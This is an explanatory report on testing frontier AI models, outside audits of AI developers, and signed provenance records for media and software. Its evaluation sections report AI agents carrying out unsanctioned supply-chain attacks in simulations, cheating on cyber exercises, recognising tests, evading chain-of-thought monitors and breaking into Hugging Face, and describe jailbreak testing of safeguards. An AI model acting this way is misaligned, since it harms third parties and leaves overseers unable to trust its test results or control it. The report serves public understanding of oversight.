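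After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised another analysis, which suggests that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely on each task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. If someone had to complete three such tasks and the multiplier applied independently to each, success on the whole sequence would be about 2.7 times as likely, with an interval from 0.4 to 18. The estimate is therefore compatible with effects ranging from a serious hindrance to a very large benefit.

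The trial is good evidence against inferring laboratory success from test scores. The researchers would almost certainly have detected the effect if the models had enabled half of the novices to finish. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave a more alarming summary of AISI's findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reporting that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Both accounts can be right, since a person may manage individual procedures with a model's help and still fail to complete a long sequence of them.

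The result means much less for the models of late 2026, which are more capable than those in the trial, and people now have more practice using such models. The trial also did not involve skilled teams, who have the hands-on experience that the novices lacked. An auditor could not cite it today as proof that a model gives novices no uplift, because it tested different models and was too small to show a moderate effect even then. It is also not evidence that current models do give novices uplift. Finding out would require a new and larger trial.

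### Testing whether safeguards hold

Government institutes often test a model's safeguards before release, by agreement with the developer. Their specialists look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. The developer can then fix the weakness before releasing the model.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that AISI's testers once found a universal jailbreak in minutes but needed several hours for the next generation of models, about 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work will deter casual misusers and give the developer more time to notice a suspicious account, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can easily supply that much work. If whoever finds a universal jailbreak shares it, others can use it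 without repeating the work.

Astra refused 91.5% of a particular set of requests. Comparing this with Sol's 59% is useful if both models faced the same set. Neither figure is the probability that a given attacker will fail, because a determined attacker will read each refusal and change the next request accordingly.

Testing also has to continue after release. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that human testers need to find a jailbreak may therefore overstate a system's protection against an attacker who automates the search.

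Institutes can also test open-weight models without asking for access once the weights are public. They have to consider users who retrain the model as well as those who try clever requests. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out was an effective safeguard, but it might not survive further training.

### Attacks nobody requested

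AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would attack real organisations during an evaluation, as agents had done in earlier tests. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which other AI models simulate the responses of websites and computer systems, so no action reached anything real. The instructions asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, and AISI turned off the filters that would normally block attacks so it could see what the model attempted.

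Astra's attacks included creating fake identities and planting malicious code in simulated open-source projects. Planting such code is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches people by corrupting software they rely on. AISI built the scenarios to look for such behaviour, so the 29.2% rate does not show how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary tasks. The filters might also have stopped some of the attempts in normal use.

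OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra, which was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. This does not contradict AISI's result, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one situation. AISI's narrower result seems more relevant to the risk of cyber attack. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

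Testers need clear rules to call an action unauthorised. In an earlier AISI exercise, Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. According to OpenAI, AISI had named the off-limits systems but had not explained how the agents could use the open internet, and AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. When instructions leave such a gap, the test may measure how a model interprets them as much as whether it respects limits.

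Cheating can also distort a capability test. AISI found that all five models in one study cheated in its cyber exercises, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some looked up solutions online, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. If testers count those runs as successes, they overstate the model's skill. They also can't rely on the model to report cheating, because the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more.

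GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18% if the runs are independent. This interval is far narrower than any of those for the cyber ranges.

### Objections to the tests

Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Limited computing budgets are one cause. AISI limits each task in one set of cyber exercises to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit.

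Evaluators can respond by testing at several budgets and using models without refusals. They can also report their results as minimums, as AISI did when it called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Weak elicitation mainly undermines reassuring results, because a model may fail a test that it would have passed with a better setup. If a model breaks into a network without cheating, it has demonstrated that capability even if the setup was poor.

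Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching, NPR reported. Tests are difficult to disguise. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities or behave unusually well. It might also attack more freely because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real, in which case Astra's 29.2% would be too high.

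Agents had already attacked real targets before AISI ran its simulations, so artificial scenarios alone do not explain the behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Evaluators can also search a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, but this will not catch every case. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade such monitoring in tests, though most of those tests instructed them to do so.

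Another complaint is that the settings are artificial, which can bias results in either direction. Zero Energy had no human defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-run company's network. But it also lacked the old and neglected systems that attackers exploit in many real organisations. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI plans to strengthen the range's isolation and to test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it. Until testers add human defenders, though, the results will show more about whether agents can break in than about whether they can avoid being caught.

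Evaluators often have too little time as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to examine Astra in five business days before its release but received only four. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days, and even the lowest assurance level allows for a few weeks. SecureBio responded by narrowing its assessment, which is honest but leaves questions unanswered when the developer decides whether to release the model.

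Cyber testers can save time by running many copies of an agent at once. Biologists can't speed up a laboratory trial this way, and Hong and colleagues published their results more than six months after the models they tested were current. A trial like theirs will usually have to follow a model's release, which is too late if the model is open-weight.

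## Who audits, on what terms, and who can act on the result

An accurate test result does not prevent an attack by itself. For an audit to reduce the risk, four conditions have to hold:

- The auditor sees the relevant facts.
- The auditor interprets them correctly.
- The auditor is free to report them.
- Someone who can change the model, its safeguards or its release acts on the report.

The weakest condition limits how much an audit can achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that each condition holds for 80% of serious flaws, independently of the others. The audit would then lead to a fix for about 41% of the flaws. If someone acted on only 20% of the reports, that would drop to about 10%, and giving auditors perfect access would raise it only to about 13%.

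*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk, which included biological weapons and disruption of critical sectors. These are opinions, and nobody has measured whether audited models cause less harm. Only about six respondents worked in industry. Respondents also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. In the United States, no law requiring such an audit was in force in 2026, so developers and evaluators negotiated the terms themselves.

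### Access inside the companies

In early 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Developers have since begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems.

The early exercises were small. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored and restricted its agents.

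On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both described giving evaluators access similar to an employee's.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six researchers from one outside evaluator, METR, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, and that it may share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

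Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. In the lowest tier, investigations are narrow and evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage of its work with Anthropic.

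OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will place six people in OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
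- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two organisations intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the researcher Sydney Von Arx said that nobody in the programme has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.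 It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Apollo's four-month assessment, with access to training records, resembles level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, while Transluce's six-week assessment is closer to level 1. But an audit at either level compares a company's conduct with its policies, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo's work is better described as verification, since it tests four specific claims, including the claim that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use.

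The audits' scope also leaves out much of the danger, because the evaluators with the deepest access look mainly at what models do unprompted, and misuse by people gets shallower scrutiny. OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they won't show whether a criminal could get past Astra's cyber filters. At Anthropic, the evaluator examining biological weapons has the least access.

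Developers have reasons to be cautious with evaluators, who often work with several competing companies. Some know enough to be useful to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have company staff observe embedded teams and to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR keeps the work of its team embedded at Anthropic from the rest of its staff. This protects secrets, but the team can't easily ask colleagues who have seen the same problem elsewhere.

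For some tests, technology can reduce the need for trust. An evaluator may not want to show a developer its secret questions about biological weapons, and the developer will not hand over its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its material. The encrypted questions and weights went into a sealed computing environment, where special hardware confirmed that only code approved by both parties was running. Only AVERI decrypted the answers.

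In the trial, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed the report used to verify the hardware. The trial used a small model that fitted on a single chip, while a frontier model would need many. Even a perfect version would cover only tests that send a model questions, and would not show an auditor how a company handles its weights or responds to warnings.

### Making sense of the evidence

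More access gives auditors more material to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to investigate. The three reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, but had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details.

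Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a similar objection about the six METR staff at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that a team that size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and leave something unreviewed. This seems right for an audit of the whole company, but it is a weaker objection to a narrow investigation, given how much two people found at OpenAI in three weeks. In the spring, METR reported a similar exercise at Anthropic, where a single employee also found several new weaknesses in three weeks. These short exercises are good at showing that flaws exist but give little idea of how many remain.

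Apollo argues that some questions can't be answered from a finished model, because a model's tendency to deceive may peak partway through training and then become hidden. It says assessors should therefore examine earlier saved versions, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo found a large change during one training run of OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version did what its grader would reward, against the developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. That result supports examining several versions. However, the behaviour was more visible in the later version, where an ordinary test could have found it, so this is not an example of hidden deception.

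OpenAI kept the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation. In its own analysis, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced it. The outside researchers could describe what the agents had done but could not check OpenAI's explanation of why.

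Specialists can also add a great deal without new access by reading a company's argument critically. METR (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. A reader without METR's experience of similar surveys might have accepted the evidence.

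### Freedom to publish

In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it knows control their conclusions, but reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek the right to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

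In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose that anything had been redacted. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Keeping the details private was reasonable, because a full description of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. Hiding the existence of redactions is harder to defend. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with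 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement. Such statements let readers know whether the missing material matters, even though they can't see it.

The later agreements are better in this respect:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff approved in advance; others on request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
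| Publication | Broad summary | Two reports | Own findings, with no company veto |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | METR can challenge them publicly |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind a finding. The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions. This rule would keep rumours out of the report, but it could also exclude a true account that only one person was willing to give.

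Transluce's terms leave a bigger gap because they prevent it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a fault in such a model, the public would not learn of it until OpenAI released the model.

The companies can also influence a report without editing it. The Hugging Face researchers said they had changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they stood by their findings. They acknowledged that some of their decisions had been shaped by fear of making developers less willing to invite evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

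METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that this pressure is not overwhelming. METR published the review in May, and Anthropic had given it employee-level access by October. One case does not show how a developer would treat an evaluator whose finding delayed a profitable release.

More than 200 researchers have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluation, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

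### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes their account.

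Both versions could be partly true, since the same conversation may help an evaluator and break a confidentiality rule. There is not enough public evidence to tell which description fits. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

Under the November terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could therefore not discuss a problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce the risk of the company finding out.

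### Who pays

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR says on its Every.org donation page that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and AISI among METR's supporters. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models.

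A level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so METR's $71 million in philanthropic funding might pay for dozens, although METR also has other research to fund. But donors can stop giving, and smaller evaluators have no comparable reserve.

Critics of the present arrangements often cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. The comparison fits Faculty better than it fits METR, which earns no fees from the companies it assesses. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Faculty's owner, Accenture, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators that do not depend on it financially, and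 Faculty does not obviously meet them, given the size of its owner's joint project with Anthropic.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors, so that developers finance audits without choosing who conducts them. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at 2025 levels. That would comfortably cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the two highest assurance levels. Brundage has raised a simpler rule that would let developers pay their auditors but not select them.

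Under either proposal, developers would still control access. An assessor paid by a fund still needs the developer to open its systems, and a developer that disliked the last report could give less access next time. The rules would also have to set a minimum level of access.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period so that they do not become too close to one company. Rotation may be difficult while so few organisations have the necessary expertise. It could also replace an experienced team with one that needs months to learn the company's systems.

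Someone also has to check the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie recommend formal accreditation, in which recognised bodies assess evaluators against agreed standards. These bodies could examine an evaluator's security and finances as well as its technical skill. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them, which could expose bad auditors. The state's SB 813, also introduced that year, resembles the voluntary certification scheme that Scholl opposes. It would make relying on a bad auditor more harmful, because the legal protection that comes with a mistaken certificate could make it harder for victims to win compensation.

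### Who can act on a finding

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that, in response to the summer pilot, it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. The pilot probably made OpenAI's systems safer, but the public has to rely on the company's account of how much.

A developer may be less willing to act when the remedy is expensive, such as delaying a model. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR can publish a warning about Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything.

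Governments could supply that authority. So far they have done so unevenly:

| | Who it covers | From when | What it requires | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 | Annual independent compliance audit | The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | August 2025, when the underlying legal duties began | Independent evaluation in specified situations, with adequate access, information and time | The European Commission can fine developers that breach the underlying law |
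| White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia | 29 September 2026 | Work with an external auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

Illinois has the clearest audit duty, but the most capable models of late 2026 may be obsolete before the first audit is due. Its revenue threshold could also exclude a small company that releases a dangerous open-weight model. New York's RAISE Act for large frontier developers takes effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, but the state will have no annual independent audit to act on.

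The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds developers whether or not they sign. Of the three arrangements in the table, only the code is already in operation and backed by a regulator. It also requires adequate time and access, which is directly relevant to rushed tests like SecureBio's four-day examination of Astra. But it leaves room for argument about what is adequate, and it does not require outside evaluation in every case.

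The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump has called "morally binding". Its signatories promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, but it does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews. NPR reports that the document signalled no government regulation for now. It may have had some effect, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its November assessments. But OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide what satisfies the accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's promise of employee-like access.

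State attorneys general have another way to act on findings about OpenAI. When the company restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity when making safety and security decisions. If an auditor found that directors had released a model with a known weakness in its biology filter to meet a sales target, that could be evidence of a breach. None of OpenAI's four current assessments checks for this, and the concession applies only to OpenAI.

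## Signed records of origin for media and software

Provenance is evidence of an item's origin and later changes to it. Unlike audits, provenance tools deal with items that reach other people, such as videos, software updates and files of model weights. The main standard for digital media is Content Credentials, an open specification for signed records of a file's origin and editing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which has over 300 members, publishes the standard (C2PA, 2025).

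### What provenance does not establish

A signed record of origin doesn't show whether the content is true. A photographer can stage an accident, and the camera will still accurately record when she took the picture. C2PA says its records involve no judgement about whether the information in them is true.

It also differs from authorship. When someone makes a video with OpenAI's Sora, OpenAI issues the record, although the user had the idea and wrote the prompt.

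A provenance check relies on evidence that someone deliberately attached to a file, so it returns no result if that evidence is missing. A detector instead examines the content itself and estimates whether AI made it. It can return a result for any file, but the result may be wrong.

A signed record usually does not identify the person responsible for a harmful file. The signature can be traced to a cryptographic key, but the key's certificate may name a company or a product rather than a person. Investigators could ask the company which customer made the file. If the key was stolen, the certificate would lead them to the key's owner instead of the thief.

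### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of smoke over a chemical plant, an editor crops it, and a reader wants to check it.

The camera creates a record called a manifest, which contains statements about the picture, a claim that ties those statements to the signer, and a signature. Every manifest must list the actions that produced the file, such as "created" or "edited". When the editor crops the picture, her software writes a new manifest that includes the original photograph as an "ingredient", along with the result of checking the original's manifest.

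Each manifest must also contain a hash, a short number computed from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a given altered file has the same hash by luck is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But the hash need not cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves location data out of the hash, which the standard allows for privacy. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, put a false location into a picture from this phone, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning.

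The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes. A certificate authority, which checks applicants' identities, issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities.

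Certificates expire, so a signer can also obtain a timestamp from an outside authority to show that the record existed while the certificate was valid. Without a timestamp, a record that was valid when signed can fail the check once the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

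The reader's software then looks for a manifest, verifies the signature, confirms that the certificate traces back to the trust list, and compares a fresh hash of the picture with the recorded one.

If the manifest is missing, the software may be able to recover a copy from an online repository. An invisible watermark in the picture can contain an identifier for that copy. The software can also compute a fingerprint, a number that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, and search for similar fingerprints. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

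A recovered record is strong evidence only if the picture's data is still intact. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), listed 60 possible combinations of results from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all 20 required a matching hash. If a social media platform has recompressed the picture, the watermark may survive but the hash will not match. The recovered record can then help an investigator, but it does not prove that the picture is unaltered. The combinations are not equally common, so 20 in 60 is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until more companies adopt the standard.

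### What a valid record proves

If the checks work as intended, a valid record proves three things:

- The protected statements have not changed since someone signed them.
- The protected parts of the file have not changed since then.
- Someone with access to the private key made the signature, and an authority on the trust list vouched for that key.

A trustworthy timestamp would also show that the record existed by a certain time. However, Golaszewski and colleagues replaced timestamps without being detected, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

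A valid record does not prove that the smoke was real or that the signer's statements were accurate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a record also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Someone can also strip a record and attach a new one with different statements, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this re-signing among the known attacks. The new record can be valid, so the reader has to consider who signed it.

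An accurate record can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph of a chemical leak. The new record correctly lists the use of AI, but a website that shows only the label "AI-modified" makes the photograph look fake. A company responsible for the leak could use that label to discredit the photographer. They recommend showing readers where the edit occurred and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

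Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the current specifications fail to meet their own security claims and that nobody should yet rely on them for journalism or legal evidence. Their demonstrations show that particular forgeries work, but not how often people attempt them. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, is more optimistic, but its high-confidence results assume that an online service both generates and signs the file under strong security. For cameras that work offline, Young and colleagues say high confidence requires special protected hardware. Both assessments can be right because a record's reliability depends heavily on who made it and which tool checks it.

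### The same logic in software

Software publishers also sign the hash of a package, and the customer's computer verifies the hash and signature before installing the package. The computer can automatically refuse an unsigned package, whereas a reader who finds no valid record with a photograph still has to decide whether to trust it.

A signature on the finished package does not show how the publisher produced it. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result. Build records are meant to expose this kind of tampering. Records made under the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework link a package's hash to the source code and the system that built it. SLSA's first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service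 to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build from the others and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

Sigstore, an open-source project, reduces the risk of stolen keys. A developer signs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, which a project's maintainers can check for signatures they did not make. A thief who takes over the account can still sign a package, but the signature will appear in the log.

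A software bill of materials lists the names and versions of the libraries in a product. It doesn't show whether those libraries are safe, but when someone finds a flaw in one, a hospital that has these lists can search them for affected machines.

Publishers of AI models can sign the hashes of their model files in the same way. A company that downloads an open-weight model can then confirm that nobody replaced the weights in transit. The signature doesn't stop a criminal from retraining the model, and the altered weights run just as well without a valid signature.

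| | Photograph | Software package | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the record | Origin, edits, any use of AI | Source code, build system, components | Hashes of the model's files |
| Usual signer | Camera, editing program or AI service | Publisher or build service | Publisher |
| What a valid record leaves open | Whether the scene was real | Whether the code is malicious | Whether the model is dangerous |
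| Response to a failed check | A viewer or platform decides | The computer can refuse to install it | The user's software can refuse to load it |

### Hard cases

A screenshot is a new file that lacks the original's record, though most people who share one do not mean to deceive anyone. Re-encoding a file and most kinds of upload also remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Decoder found that saving a Sora video with the browser's "Save as" command removed its record, while Sora's download button kept it.

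In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. Within weeks the photographer Adam Horshack had used a flaw in the camera to get it to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued.

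Revoking the certificates did not solve the problem, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default and Nikon could not make other companies' software do so. When Horshack forced the tools to check, his pictures correctly failed. The specification makes this check optional because of privacy concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues later found that one Adobe tool still accepted the signature and another tool rejected it, but neither told the user about the revocation.

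A fake voice on a live call is harder still. If a caller imitates a chief executive and asks an accountant for an urgent payment, the accountant has no file to check. C2PA has extended its standard to live video for broadcasts and streaming, but an ordinary telephone call carries no such record. American telephone companies sign calling numbers under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, but a valid signature concerns only the caller's right to use the number and does not identify the speaker. The accountant would do better to hang up and call a number already on file.

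A trusted person can sign malicious code, as happened with xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor, which could have given its creator control of some servers over the internet. Checking the signature would not have exposed the problem, because the releases came from an authorised maintainer. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor after investigating why logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux.

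A build record might have helped somewhat, because part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public source code. A strict comparison of the two could have revealed this. But the malicious program was in the public source code, disguised as test data, and a maintainer could have hidden the activating code there too. Only people who read the code closely or watch how it behaves can catch code hidden this way. The signature was more useful afterwards, when it helped other developers decide which of Jia Tan's contributions to review. It did not reveal who was behind the name, which was probably an alias.

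### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Journalists tested large social media platforms three times in 2025 and 2026, using AI-generated posts:

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | None kept the record; one disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 correctly labelled (33%) |
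| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) examined whether the video's record of origin survived and whether viewers saw a notice. Only YouTube showed a notice, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used just one video, but all eight platforms removed its record under their default settings, so removal was probably routine at the time.

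The publication Indicator counted labels. A label doesn't mean that anyone can still inspect the file's history, because a platform can read a record, add a label and then discard the record. Indicator found in its second audit that every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator's percentages depend on the mix of files it uploaded, because results varied with the AI tool, the device and the platform.

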